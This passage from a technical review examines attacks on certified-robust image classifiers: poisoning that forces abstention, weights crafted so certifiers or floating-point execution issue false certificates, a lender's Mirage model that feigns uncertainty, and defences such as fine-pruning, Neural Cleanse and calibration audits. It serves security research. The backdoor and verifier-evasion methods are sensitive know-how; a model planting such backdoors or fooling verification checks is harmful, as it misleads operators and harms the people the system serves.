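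The accuracy figure is an average over networks trained for different values of ε, so the network for 0.05 may have done better or worse than 8.8 per cent. If the average gives equal weight to the five radii in the published results, this network could have reached at most 44 per cent, and only if the other four got every digit wrong. Even then, more than half of its certificates would be for wrong labels. The first estimate is probably close, because random guessing gives about 10 per cent and training on random labels does not steer a network away from the right digit.

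The table shows the same subtraction for the other radii, using the average accuracy each time. All figures are percentages of triggered images, for networks with certified training.

| ε | Abstention, no attack | Abstention, poisoned | Certified, poisoned | Certified and wrong, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.8 | 50.8 | 49.2 | 40.4 |
| 0.02 | 2.8 | 66.2 | 33.8 | 25.0 |
| 0.03 | 3.5 | 54.1 | 45.9 | 37.1 |
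| 0.04 | 4.3 | 15.3 | 84.7 | 75.9 |
| 0.05 | 5.2 | 6.4 | 93.6 | 84.8 |

The poison mostly causes abstention at ε = 0.02 but rarely does at 0.05, where online certification does not flag the attack. Even if every input carried the trigger, an operator monitoring the abstention rate would see it rise only from 5.2 to 6.4 per cent. The system would return wrong digits with certificates attached instead of passing those inputs to the fallback. The attack therefore damages the system's integrity but barely affects its availability.

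In these experiments, certified training therefore protected only against abstention. At ε = 0.04, the adversarially trained network lost every certificate on triggered images, so an online system would have accepted none of its wrong labels for them. With certified training, the system would have accepted wrong labels for about three quarters of the triggered images. However, the adversarially trained network was hardly a practical alternative, because it also failed certification on 71 per cent of clean images.

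The likely cause, as Lorenz and colleagues conjecture, is that certified training pushes a network to predict some label robustly even when the training labels carry no information. The network can do this without being confident. Suppose its logit for "3" is 0.01, its logit for "8" is 0, and all the others are far lower. It then assigns a probability of about 50.2 per cent to "3" and 49.8 per cent to "8". If neither logit can move by more than 0.004 within the perturbation set, "3" stays at or above 0.006 and "8" at or below 0.004, so the certifier issues a certificate for "3". Lorenz and colleagues do not report the margins on triggered images, which would show whether the poisoned networks behaved this way.

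A conventional backdoor lets the attacker choose which wrong label the system returns, which random labels do not. It should pass an online check at least as easily, because it gives the target label a wide margin and certified training also narrows the bounds around the poisoned pictures. Lorenz and colleagues did not test a backdoor with a fixed target label, so their results do not show how often its wrong labels would be certifiable.

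### Errors in the certifier's code

The certificates above are valid proofs of stability. Faulty certifier software can also issue false certificates, for predictions that are not stable at all.

Tobler and colleagues wrote a Lipschitz-based certifier in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier that checks code against a formal specification. Their specification requires that whenever the program certifies an output, no input within ε of the original can get a different label. They based the design on a certifier that Leino, Wang and Fredrikson published in 2021, and found three flaws in that program while working on their own.

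One flaw made the program certify any output whose scores were all equal. The program adds an extra output meaning "not robust" and gives it the highest score that any competing class could reach within ε. If this score is below the predicted class's score, the program issues a certificate. It should exclude only the predicted class from the competitors, but it excluded every class with the same score. When all the scores were equal, no competitors remained, so the program issued a certificate for any radius.

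Tied scores are the worst case for robustness, because the input lies on the boundary between classes and a tiny change can alter the label. Tobler and colleagues confirmed that an attacker who knows the weights can find inputs with tied scores for networks trained on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion MNIST, a collection of clothing pictures. The random-label attack also pushes the scores on triggered images towards equality, but this error occurs only when the scores tie exactly.

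Another flaw concerned the Lipschitz constant, which bounds how quickly the gap between two logits can change. Tobler and colleagues took an ordinary MNIST network with no robustness training and altered its weights without meaningfully changing its true Lipschitz constants. The earlier program then computed constants that were far too small and reported a certified accuracy of 98.42 per cent at an ℓ2 radius of 1.58. Tobler and colleagues found adversarial examples within that radius for 8,682 of the 10,000 test images, and the program had certified all 8,682. A supplier could publish such a network with a false claim of robustness, and the certifier would appear to confirm the claim when customers ran it.

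The remaining flaw came from rounding. For networks with extremely small weights, the program could compute a Lipschitz constant of zero, which implies that no change to the input affects the gap.

Fixing these bugs would still leave a weakness in the method. Lipschitz-based certifiers must calculate how much each weight matrix can stretch a vector. The earlier program used the power method, which starts with some vector, multiplies it repeatedly by the matrix and its transpose, and measures how much the matrix stretches the result. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a review of ten years of research on these networks, points out that the estimate approaches the true value from below, so stopping early gives a constant that is too small and a certified radius that is too large.

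A matrix that doubles the first coordinate and leaves the second unchanged can stretch a vector by at most 2. Starting from the vector (1, 1), the power method estimates this maximum as 1.58 and then 1.96. If the gap between the logits is 2 and this matrix is the only source of sensitivity, the true certified radius is 2/2 = 1, but stopping at the first estimate gives 2/1.58 = 1.26. Gram iteration, which Tobler and colleagues use instead, works on the matrix as a whole and approaches the maximum from above. Its first two estimates are 2.24 and 2.03, so stopping early only makes the radius too small, which is safe.

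Ordinary tests would probably not have exposed any of these flaws. On untampered networks, the certified shares from the two programs differed by only 0.02 percentage points on MNIST, 0.05 on Fashion MNIST and 0.30 on CIFAR-10. The errors matter mainly when an attacker chooses the weights or the inputs.

The verified program handles only networks with fully connected layers, ReLU functions and no bias terms. It is also slow to prepare. Computing the constants took 17 minutes for MNIST and 19 hours for CIFAR-10, although each certificate then took only about eight milliseconds. The CIFAR-10 network was only 57.7 per cent accurate, about 30 points below the best networks of this kind.

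### When the deployed network computes something else

Even correct certifier code usually analyses the network as if it computed with exact real numbers. Deployed networks use floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of significant digits and round the result of every operation. The order of additions can therefore change a sum.

*No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) uses the number 2⁵³ to show that the order of operations can change a floating-point result. In 64-bit double precision, the next representable number after 2⁵³ is 2⁵³ + 2. Calculating 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ from left to right gives 0, because 2⁵³ + 1 rounds down to 2⁵³. Reordering the sum as 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 gives 1.

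A neuron may add up hundreds or thousands of products, and the order of addition depends on the processor, the software library and the number of images in a batch. On parallel hardware, the order can change between runs. In most networks, the resulting rounding differences are tiny and affect the classification only of inputs very close to a boundary between classes.

Jia and Rinard (2020) searched systematically for such inputs in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*. They changed the brightness of test images until a complete verifier, MIPVerify, could only just certify them, then looked for nearby images that the running network labelled differently. They tried 64 images with each of five ways of computing the network's convolutions and succeeded in 82 of the 320 cases. The fastest method, which also has the largest rounding errors, accounted for 32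 of these.

Loose bounds give incomplete certifiers some protection. CROWN certified 29 of the 32 original MNIST images but none of the versions that lay almost on the boundary. Jia and Rinard still produced false certificates from CROWN when they could choose the network's design and weights.

Szász and colleagues built networks that behave normally on some machines and wrongly on others. The trigger is a property of the computing environment, such as numerical precision or the order of additions, so the input needs no special pattern. One network labelled 98.11 per cent of MNIST test images correctly in 64-bit arithmetic but 0.11 per cent in 32-bit arithmetic.

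The tests covered eight verifiers in ten configurations, using the first 100 MNIST test images. A verifier passed only if it certified none of the images as robust and correctly classified. Each configuration was tested on one network that misbehaved at a different precision from the verifier's own, and on three networks whose behavior depended on the order of additions. The order tests used eight environments, one for each combination of two software libraries, two kinds of processor and two batch sizes.

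| Network | Where it misbehaved | Configurations that caught it |
|---|---|---|
| Responds to precision | One of two precisions | 0 of 10 |
| Responds to order, easiest to catch | 5 of 8 environments | 10 of 10 |
| Responds to order, harder | 1 of 8 environments | 4 of 10 |
| Responds to order, hardest | 0 of 8 environments | 0 of 10 |

None of the verifiers caught every network. The failure on the precision network is the clearest, because its accuracy collapsed when it ran at the other precision. The hardest order-dependent network never misbehaved in the environments that Szász and colleagues tried. They argue that verifiers should catch it anyway, because it is hard to list every order a complex system might use. Missing this network shows that the verifiers do not cover every possible order, but it is not an example of a failure in practice.

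A customer could detect these particular networks by measuring accuracy on the deployed system, where an accuracy of 0.11 per cent would be obvious. The test may also need to use the same batch size as the deployed system. With the PyTorch library on a graphics processor, the easiest network was 98.11 per cent accurate on batches of ten images but 0.11 per cent accurate on single images. Developers often evaluate a network in large batches, while a camera system may process one image at a time.

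The formally verified certifier has the same gap, because its proof assumes that the network runs in exact arithmetic. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, tested whether the certifier's bounds were loose enough to absorb rounding errors. For networks with normal weights, he found false certificates only for specially constructed inputs and at radii of about two millionths or less, and none for ordinary test images at the usual radii.

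Murray then altered the weights of the same three networks so that rounding errors grew by about six orders of magnitude on MNIST, while the certifier's constants stayed the same. Accuracy on MNIST fell from 98.40 to 98.33 per cent. In the altered networks, he found false certificates for 24 MNIST images at a radius of 0.3, 204 Fashion MNIST images at 0.25 and 370 CIFAR-10 images at 0.141. These were 0.25, 2.5 and 7.9 per cent of each network's certificates. The true numbers may be higher, since a search can miss adversarial examples.

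These attacks generally require direct access to the weights, because the attacker has to set them precisely. An attacker who only adds training images has much less control over rounding errors, and none of these experiments used poisoned data.

### Certifying what actually runs

Better arithmetic and verified code can prevent the false certificates described above, but they cannot help when a stable prediction is wrong. One remedy is to certify the network for the arithmetic it will use. Szász and colleagues note that interval bounds are sound for a deployed network if its operations always run in the same order and the certifier matches that order and the network's precision and rounding. The guarantee does not extend to systems whose order varies from run to run, unless the certifier covers all the variations.

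Jia and Rinard consider leaving a small safety margin for numerical error by verifying a network at ε = 0.1 but claiming robustness only at 0.09999. They reject this because an attacker who chooses the weights can enlarge the error, as Murray later did.

Murray instead calculates a bound, E, on the rounding error for the specific network. He adds it to the usual check, so the gap between the logits must exceed K·ε + E rather than K·ε, where K is the Lipschitz constant. E covers the effect of rounding at the input and everywhere else in the perturbation set. The new check rejected every false certificate he had found and certified nothing on the tampered networks at the standard radii.

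The additional term also removes some valid certificates. In 32-bit arithmetic, the certified share fell from 95.74 to 95.50 per cent on MNIST, but from 46.12 to 18.90 per cent on CIFAR-10. Measuring the rounding error with a more precise run of the network raised the CIFAR-10 figure to 32.95 per cent. There was no loss in 64-bit arithmetic, but the method certified nothing in 16-bit arithmetic, which is a serious limitation for systems that use low precision to save time and memory.

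GPUPoly, an older verifier that also accounts for floating-point execution, did much worse in its 32-bit mode. In Murray's comparison, its certified accuracy was at most 0.02 per cent on four of the five networks and 90.46 per cent on the fifth, the MNIST network.

Another approach is to analyse the network as a computer program, including its floating-point operations. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) tested seven general-purpose software verifiers on 912 problems, with a limit of 900 seconds each. Most attempts were inconclusive, and about 3 per cent of all results were wrong. The reported counts imply that 22 per cent of the definite answers were wrong, counting both false proofs and false alarms. These tools are not yet a dependable way to check a deployed network.

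Fixed-point arithmetic avoids much of the problem. It represents each number as a whole number of small units, such as 1/256, so additions are exact in any order as long as the total fits in the available memory. Multiplications may still need rounding, but the error has a known limit. Jia and Rinard suggest restricting weights and intermediate values in a similar way, so that rounding the final result removes all numerical error. The developer must certify this restricted network, because a certificate for the original does not apply to it. When Jia and Rinard wrote, there was much less research on robust training for such networks than for ordinary ones.

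Verifying the certifier's code addresses programming errors such as the one with tied scores, but the proof covers only what its specification describes. The certifier may also receive the wrong network. *TorchLean* (2026) gives the example of an export program that pads image edges by a different rule. The resulting certificate may be valid for the exported network but not apply to the one the developer meant to certify.

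*TorchLean* reduces this risk by using one definition of the network for both execution and verification, inside Lean, a system for writing and checking mathematical proofs. It still relies on fast numerical routines that its proofs do not cover. Murray's certifier has a similar gap, because he checked the theory with a proof assistant but wrote the program in ordinary Python. He compared its exact-arithmetic part with the verified certifier on three networks, and the results matched. The new part, which accounts for floating-point errors, has only been audited manually.

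## Forced abstention and its cost to the system

An operator who certifies live predictions depends on a model, a certifier and a fallback. Lorenz and colleagues assess this combination against two standard computer security goals. Integrity means the system does its task well even under attack, and availability means it delivers an answer in time and within budget. The choice of fallback determines which of the two suffers when the model abstains.

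### Utility and cost

Some fallbacks always produce an answer, but a worse one. Let a be the abstention rate, and let u_model and u_fallback be the average quality of the two kinds of answer, such as the share that are correct. The average over all inputs is then

u_total = (1 − a) · u_model + a · u_fallback.

Suppose the model is right 98 per cent of the time when it answers, and the hand-written rules used when it abstains are right 80 per cent of the time. The poisoned MNIST network with ordinary training, described earlier, abstained on 13.4 per cent of clean images and 84.4 per cent of triggered ones at ε = 0.02. At these rates, the system would correctly answer about 95.6 per cent of clean images and 82.8 per cent of triggered ones.

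Other fallbacks keep the quality of the answers but need more time or money. The average cost per input is

c_total = c_model + a · c_fallback.

The model always runs first, so the time the fallback takes is added to the model's. A network classifies an image in milliseconds, while a person needs at least seconds. Lorenz and colleagues put the difference at about three orders of magnitude. If a prediction takes 1 unit of time and a human review takes 1,000, the average is 135 units for a clean image and 845 for a triggered one.

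The utility formula treats u_model as constant, but a certifier can certify a poisoned network's wrong labels on triggered inputs, so 82.8 per cent is probably too high. The attack does less harm if the fallback is better than the model. With an expert reviewer as the fallback, the answers may improve as abstention rises, and only the cost gets worse.

### What each fallback gives up

Lorenz and colleagues sort fallbacks by whether they sacrifice integrity or availability. The table follows their division and adds a column for what happens when an attacker keeps forcing the model to abstain.

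| Fallback | The system gives up | Effect of repeated forced abstention |
|---|---|---|
| Constant or random answer | Integrity | The answers ignore the input |
| Hand-written rules | Integrity | Quality falls to that of the rules |
| Simpler, more robust model | Integrity | Quality falls to that of the simpler model |
| No action, such as refusing a login or stopping a car | Availability | Legitimate users get no service |
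| Slower, more precise certifier | Availability | Computing costs rise and cases wait |
| Human review | Availability | Reviewers fall behind |

Changing the input cannot alter a constant fallback answer, but an attacker who can force abstention knows that answer in advance. If a spam filter delivers every message it cannot certify, a spammer can put the trigger in each message and reach every inbox. If the filter blocks those messages instead, an attacker could stop legitimate mail by hiding the trigger in a popular newsletter template.

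A slower certifier can help only with predictions that are truly robust, and it needs a lot of computing time. The evaluations in the first section gave α,β-CROWN up to 1,000 seconds per image. If every case used the full limit, one machine could handle 86 cases a day. For 10,000 images a day, the operator would need 16 machines for clean traffic and 98 if every image carried the trigger.

A cascade that passes uncertified inputs to a second certified model can be less robust than it seems, as Mangal, Wang and colleagues (2023) show in *On the Perils of Cascading Robust Classifiers*. In the earlier two-neuron example, lowering x1 from 0.6 to 0.52 removes the certificate for A, so the system would turn to the second model. If that model certifies B, the attacker has changed the system's answer with a perturbation smaller than ε. Both certificates are still valid, because each covers only its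 own model.

### How much triggered traffic the attacker needs

The abstention rate a in both formulas is an average over all traffic. An attacker who wants to raise it must get triggered inputs into that traffic, a condition that Lorenz and colleagues leave implicit when they describe a model that constantly abstains. If a share q of the inputs carries the trigger, and the model abstains on a share a0 of ordinary inputs and a1 of triggered ones, then

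a = (1 − q) · a0 + q · a1.

Suppose a system receives 10,000 inputs a day and has enough reviewers for 1,500 cases. These traffic and staffing figures are invented, but the abstention rates are those of the MNIST network above, a0 = 13.4 per cent and a1 = 84.4 per cent. On a normal day the reviewers receive about 1,340 cases, with a standard deviation of about 34 from random variation, so a capacity of 1,500 looks comfortable.

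Each triggered input that replaces an ordinary one adds 0.844 − 0.134 = 0.71 cases on average. The spare capacity is 160 cases, so about 225 triggered inputs a day (q = 2.25 per cent) use it up. If the attacker's inputs arrive on top of the usual 10,000, about 190 are enough.

Above that point, the backlog grows every day. At q = 10 per cent, the reviewers receive 2,050 cases a day and finish 1,500. After 30 days, 16,500 cases are waiting, which is eleven days of work. The average cost per input has risen by only about half, so the cost formula understates the harm to a system with a fixed number of reviewers.

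Disabling the model takes far more triggered traffic. When half of all inputs carry the trigger, the model abstains on 48.9 per cent of all inputs. Even at q = 1, it would still answer 15.6 per cent. In a service with many users, an attacker is therefore much more likely to overload the fallback than to stop the model from answering altogether.

Certified training reduces the abstention rate to 2.8 per cent on clean inputs and 66.2 per cent on triggered ones in the same MNIST experiments. The attacker would now need about 1,920 triggered inputs a day to fill a review capacity of 1,500. But an operator who sees only 280 cases a day is unlikely to keep paying for that much capacity. If the operator cuts it in proportion, to about 313, about 53 triggered inputs a day are enough to exhaust it. A model that rarely abstains can therefore make the system easier to overload, because it gives the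 operator a reason to keep less review capacity.

Lorenz and colleagues conclude that the fallback must be able to handle the system's full load. In the first example, that means at least 8,440 reviews a day, more than five times the existing capacity. An operator who can limit q needs less review capacity. Since a1 cannot exceed 1, the overall abstention rate cannot exceed (1 − q) · a0 + q, however effective the backdoor is. If no more than 5 per cent of inputs can carry a trigger, the reviewers will on average receive at most 1,773 cases a day. The operator does not know the trigger and so cannot measure q, but can limit it indirectly, for example by capping submissions per account.

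### Traffic signs and app review

In the car scenario of Lorenz and colleagues, the attacker's sticker may be on only a tiny share of all road signs, but q is 1 for every car that passes one of them. Each driver is the fallback for only one car, so abstentions don't build up in a shared queue. The harm depends on whether that driver is paying attention, and a car without a driver would have to stop.

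The scenario assumes that the car hands over control whenever it cannot certify a sign. No manufacturer could accept that rule at present, because the certifier fails too often even without an attack. On the German traffic sign data, with certified training, it failed on 16.8 per cent of ordinary images at ε = 0.005, so the driver would have to take over at about every sixth sign. A practical system would compare several camera frames, consult a map or keep to the last known speed limit, and each of these measures would also weaken the attack.

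A car that checks several frames and accepts the first certificate it finds would probably misread some signs. In the indirect attack with certified training at ε = 0.005, the certifier succeeded on 40.8 per cent of triggered signs, but average accuracy on those signs was only 29.1 per cent. If ten frames gave independent results, the car would get at least one certificate in 99.5 per cent of cases. The true figure would be lower because real frames of the same sign are similar.

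The app store scenario fits the traffic formula better, because a fixed number of manual reviewers serves all developers. If the attacker hid the trigger in a popular library and 5 per cent of submissions contained it, a store with the rates and staffing in the illustration would receive 1,695 cases a day, 195 more than it could review. Honest developers would have to wait for their updates to be approved. A cap on submissions per account would not help, since the apps come from many unrelated accounts.

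The scenario assumes a working certifier for program code and reviewers who treat every app as a new case. A reviewer who sees hundreds of apps with the same library in the queue may suspect the library, review it once and release the apps together. The denial of service might then last only days. In the meantime, the store's managers could be tempted to shorten reviews or accept uncertified predictions, which would give actual malware a better chance of getting through.

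### Forcing abstention without a backdoor

An attacker who controls some of the inputs may not need to alter the training data. The crudest method is to flood the system with noise or ambiguous images. Submission limits and simple filters help against this because the inputs look strange.

The attack in *Degradation Attacks on Certifiably Robust Neural Networks* (Leino, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) is harder to notice. It uses changes within ε that keep the label but remove the certificate, as in the two-neuron example. The paper's experiments show that such attacks work against several leading certified defences of the time.

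A more precise certifier does not remove this weakness, because every sound certifier must abstain on inputs within ε of a decision boundary. Sometimes abstaining serves no purpose. Leino and Fredrikson's *Relaxing Local Robustness* gives the example of an image that shows subjects of two classes, where either label would be acceptable. The paper proposes weaker safety properties that do not require strict separation between classes in such cases. These could reduce needless abstention, but not where confusing two labels is dangerous, as with a stop sign and a speed limit sign.

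How serious these attacks look also depends on how researchers score rejections. One common measure, robust error with detection, lets a defence reject slightly altered inputs without penalty, so a system that abstained after any change would score well. *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection* (2023) instead adds up the losses from wrong labels and from rejections that an attacker causes. The user sets the penalty for a rejection, which could be low for a photo album and high for a car.

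Given the 2ε condition described earlier, one remedy is to train the network for a radius of 2ε and certify at ε. Lorenz and colleagues report that, on MNIST with ordinary training and no backdoor, the certifier succeeded on 87.5 per cent of images at ε = 0.02 but only 18.9 per cent at 0.04. Up to about 69 per cent of images could therefore lose their certificates to changes of at most 0.02, though the true share may be much smaller, because many failures at 0.04 may come from loose bounds. With certified training for a radius of 0.04, the certifier succeeded on 95.7 per cent of images at that radius. A complete certifier working at 0.02 would therefore still certify at least those images after any change of up to 0.02.

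The accuracy lost to this remedy depends on the task. On MNIST, certified training for the larger radius reduces accuracy very little. On CIFAR-10, the standard accuracy of the AD-CERT networks in the first section fell from 79.21 to 53.69 per cent when the radius rose fourfold, from 2/255 to 8/255. Doubling the radius should reduce accuracy less, but probably still by too much for many users.

A dishonest supplier could meet the stricter requirement and still plant a backdoor. In the direct attack at ε = 0.04, the network kept certificates on 95.6 per cent of clean images and only 10.5 per cent of triggered ones. Lorenz and colleagues do not report this network's certification rate on triggered images at 0.02, so how much a doubled radius protects against a backdoor is unknown.

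A planted trigger also has practical advantages over a degradation attack. Whoever applies it needs no knowledge of the network, and other people can spread it unknowingly. A degradation attack needs a separate calculation for each input, which is difficult with a moving camera and impossible for apps that other developers submit. But a defender can search for a fixed trigger and filter it out, whereas the small changes in a degradation attack can differ every time.

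Training access is mostly a convenience for an attacker targeting a store that accepts files from anyone. It matters much more where the attacker cannot compute a new change for each input, as with road signs and shared libraries.

### Use in practice

These attacks need a system that certifies its live predictions. There is little sign of such systems outside research, and as of October 2026 nobody appears to have documented one in commercial use. *Position*, a 2025 paper by Cullen, Montague and colleagues on whether certified robustness makes models secure, argues that significant challenges remain before anyone can meaningfully deploy certification. It points out that practitioners have no clear criteria for judging a certification scheme, and that a "guaranteed" robustness claim can create risks by raising users' expectations.

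They also describe a paradox of "detection without distinction". Degradation attacks illustrate the practical difficulty, since an operator cannot tell from a missing certificate whether someone tampered with the input or the input was simply close to a boundary. Even an unusual number of abstentions is not enough to conclude that an attack is under way.

*Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, by Leino, Wang and Fredrikson, presents a Lipschitz-based certifier designed to run efficiently, so speed is not always the main obstacle. Low certified accuracy is harder to overcome. If a classifier's predictions are both correct and certified for about a third of small colour photographs, the fallback must handle most inputs even without an attack.

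Forced abstention is a design problem for future certified systems rather than a documented threat to current ones, because no deployments have been publicly described, though private ones may exist. Many institutions already let models abstain when their confidence is low, and the utility, cost and traffic formulas also apply to those systems.

### When the owner causes the abstention

The company that runs a model may itself gain from abstentions. *Confidential Guardian* (Rabanser, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical lender that wants to avoid certain applicants without openly rejecting them. The lender trains its model to give low-confidence predictions for these applicants, declares their cases "uncertain" and puts the applicants through a review so burdensome that many give up, so regulators see few outright rejections.

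The Mirage attack needs no trigger. The owner chooses a region of the input space, such as borrowers under 35 with a credit score below 600 who want a home improvement loan. In the traffic formula, q is the share of ordinary customers who fall into that region, and they arrive without any help from the attacker.

Outside the region, training uses the usual cross-entropy loss. Inside, it pulls the model's probabilities towards a nearly even distribution. With C classes and a small bias b, the target is

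- b + (1 − b)/C for the correct class
- (1 − b)/C for every other class.

The loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from this target. When a loan has two outcomes, repaid or not, and b = 0.2, the target probabilities are 0.6 for the correct outcome and 0.4 for the other. The correct outcome is still the more probable one, so accuracy does not fall. But if the lender abstains whenever the highest probability is below 0.7, it abstains on nearly everyone in the region.

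Mirage lowers a model's confidence, while the backdoor of Lorenz and colleagues removes its certificates. Both shrink the right answer's lead but keep it on top, as does the four-loss version of the direct attack. An owner could presumably train a certified model to lose its certificates for a group of people in the same way, although nobody seems to have tested this.

Rabanser and colleagues also prove that a provider can add neurons to an existing network to raise chosen logits inside a box-shaped region without changing anything outside it. A cryptographic proof that the provider ran its network correctly does not protect against this, because the manipulation is in the network itself. A proof of the whole training process might help, but current methods can handle only simple models.

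Confidential Guardian, the audit they propose, looks for a mismatch between confidence and accuracy. In a well-calibrated model, about 60 per cent of predictions made with 60 per cent confidence are correct. Mirage leaves a group of predictions that have low confidence but are usually right. The audit runs as follows:

1. The provider commits to a model, so it cannot swap in another one during the audit.
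2. It runs the model on a reference data set and proves cryptographically that the reported probabilities come from that model.
3. The protocol sorts the predictions into bins by confidence.
4. It compares average confidence with accuracy in each bin and reveals only whether every difference is below a limit set in advance.

The proofs are zero-knowledge, so the auditor learns the result but nothing else about the model. In the table, the overall calibration error is the average difference across the bins, weighted by the number of predictions in each. The targeted bin is the one where Mirage places its victims.

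| Data set | Share of data in the region | Accuracy in the region, before → after | Overall calibration error, before → after | Error in the targeted bin | Proof time per reference point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic points | 5.31% | 100% → 100% | 0.033 → 0.091 | 0.372 | 0.033 s |
| CIFAR-100, willow trees | 1.00% | 91.98% → 92.15% | 0.066 → 0.182 | 0.585 | under 333 s |
| UTKFace, white men | 22.92% | 61.68% → 61.75% | 0.067 → 0.173 | 0.329 | 333 s |
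| Credit, the borrowers above | 2.16% | 93.61% → 93.73% | 0.009 → 0.029 | 0.114 | 0.42 s |
| Adult, married professionals | 8.39% | 76.32% → 76.25% | 0.011 → 0.023 | 0.092 | 0.73 s |

An audit that measured only accuracy would have missed the attack on every data set. The calibration errors rose clearly, but the signal was weaker on the loan and income data than on the image data. With two classes, confidence cannot fall below 50 per cent, so the manipulated predictions probably share their bin with many genuinely uncertain ones. On the Credit data, predictions with 60 per cent confidence and 93.7 per cent accuracy would give an error of 0.34 in a bin of their own, but the measured error was 0.114.

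The overall error may also make Mirage look easier to catch than it is. Willows make up 1 per cent of the CIFAR-100 images, and altering 1 per cent of the predictions can change the overall error by at most 0.02, but it rose by 0.116. Either the training also changed the model's confidence on other images, or the reference set contained more than the stated 1 per cent of willows. A more careful attacker could avoid such side effects, so the check on each bin is the more reliable part of the audit.

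The reference data must contain enough people from the targeted region. As Rabanser and colleagues removed more of them, the audit became steadily less able to detect the attack. An auditor who doesn't know which group the lender has singled out therefore needs broad data. As with offline test sets, the lender should not have seen the data in advance, and the data will not reveal an unknown trigger. A poor result does not prove bad intent, since models can be badly calibrated by accident.

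The time and communication required are acceptable for small models. At 0.42 seconds and 2.79 megabytes per point, a reference set of 10,000 loan applications would take 70 minutes and 28 gigabytes of communication. For the face model, the estimated 333 seconds and 1.27 gigabytes per point would add up to about 39 days and 12.7 terabytes. These figures assume one laptop processes the points one at a time, so more machines would shorten the time.

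### EU rules and NIST guidance

Lorenz and colleagues cite the European Union's proposed rules as a reason to build systems with a human fallback. The final AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, is less specific. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to be resilient to errors and faults, and lists backup or fail-safe plans as a possible way to achieve this. Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee such a system, override its output and stop it. Neither article requires certification or limits how often a system may abstain.

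Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to take measures, where appropriate, to prevent, detect and respond to poisoning attacks, which manipulate the training data or pretrained components. It also covers inputs designed to make a model err. A backdoor that forces abstention fits the wording on training data and components, even if the model's label stays correct.

However, these duties would apply more directly to the lender than to the car or the app store. The Act lists assessing people's creditworthiness as a high-risk use. It leaves the detailed requirements for cars to separate vehicle legislation, and it does not list an app store's malware scanner as high-risk.

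In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) offers voluntary guidance. Its 2023 AI Risk Management Framework names data poisoning as a security concern. It advises organisations to show that a system can fail safely, especially beyond the limits of its knowledge, and to assign responsibility for switching it off. NIST's 2025 taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, also voluntary, describes poisoning, backdoors and possible mitigations in more detail. None of these documents specifies how much forced abstention a fallback must be able to handle, so an organisation could follow all this advice and still have a fallback that 225 triggered inputs a day can overload.

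## Finding and removing a certification backdoor

An operator who finds a certification backdoor before deployment, or removes it without finding it, needs only a much smaller fallback. Lorenz and colleagues tested three existing defences against their own certification backdoor: fine-pruning, Neural Cleanse and trojan network detection. All three were designed for backdoors that cause wrong labels, and each relies on an assumption that a certification backdoor need not satisfy.

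### Defences built for wrong labels

Fine-pruning assumes that the neurons that respond to the trigger are idle on clean inputs. The defender runs a small set of trusted images through the network, removes the neurons with the lowest average activation, and briefly trains the rest on the same images. Lorenz and colleagues applied this to an MNIST network trained in the ordinary way on data that an attacker had poisoned with randomly labelled images. They pruned the last hidden layer, which has 128 neurons, and certified at ε = 0.02. All figures in the table are percentages.

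| Neurons pruned | Clean, accuracy | Clean, certified | Triggered, accuracy | Triggered, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.4 | 86.6 | 29.3 | 15.6 |
| 25 | 98.5 | 87.5 | 25.2 | 36.3 |
| 50 | 98.3 | 89.0 | 36.4 | 31.8 |
| 75 | 97.8 | 90.8 | 63.6 | 38.0 |

After the heaviest pruning, an online system would still abstain on 62 per cent of triggered images, compared with 9.2 per cent of clean ones. But pruning more than doubled the accuracy on triggered images and raised the certified share of clean ones, so Lorenz and colleagues are too harsh on it when they conclude that current defences have little to no effect. Heavier pruning might have done more, since clean accuracy had fallen by only 0.6 points when they stopped at 75 per cent.

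The backdoor probably survives because it doesn't need neurons of its own. The network can bring the logits closer together by changing the activity of neurons that it also uses to recognise digits, and those neurons are active on clean images. This is a conjecture, since the study does not report which neurons respond to the trigger.

A network can gain certificates without recovering. After a quarter of the neurons were removed, the certified share of triggered images rose to 36.3 per cent, but accuracy fell to 25.2 per cent. At least 11 per cent of the triggered images therefore had a certificate for the wrong digit.

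Neural Cleanse looks for a label that is unusually easy to reach. For each label, it computes the smallest pattern that makes the network assign that label to every image in a clean set. In a network where a white square means "truck", a few pixels are enough for "truck", while every other label needs a much larger pattern. The method flags such an outlier, takes its pattern as the likely trigger and uses it to repair the network. Lorenz and colleagues found no outlier in their network, because random labels do not make any one class easier to reach, so the method had no pattern to use for the repair.

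Trojan network detection constructs inputs that strongly activate a network's internal neurons, then compares the logits on these inputs with those on ordinary images. It flags the network as suspect if the logits change by a large amount. In the network with the certification backdoor, all the logits changed by similar amounts, so the method did not flag it.

These results come from small networks and from defences that existed by 2021. Newer detectors such as FeatureRE and UNICORN also search for triggers in a network's internal features. In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) tested these two detectors and Neural Cleanse on a new backdoor in larger image classifiers. On a scale from 0 (guessing) to 1 (perfect detection), the detectors averaged only 0.12. But that backdoor has a target label, so the test does not show how the newer detectors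 would handle one that only removes certificates.

### Countermeasures for an altered denoiser

Li, Pang and colleagues looked for defences against DIFF2, their backdoor in the denoiser. They tested these defences mainly on purification, so the figures may not apply to certification.

Re-projection limits how far purification can change an image, by pulling each purified pixel back to within a fixed distance of its original value. It could stop a denoiser that adds a harmful pattern, but it did not stop DIFF2, whose denoiser preserves a pattern already in the input. The attack succeeded on 85.6 per cent of triggered images with a limit of 8/255 and on 87.4 per cent with 16/255, slightly more than the 81.7 per cent in the main test. The tighter limit also undid the purification of ordinary adversarial examples, on which accuracy was 33.4 per cent, compared with about 84 per cent in the main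 tests.

Re-projection would not suit a smoothing system. The radius formula holds only if the label of each noisy copy depends on that copy alone, so the system cannot pull the result towards the original input. Pulling it towards the noisy copy instead would bring back the noise.

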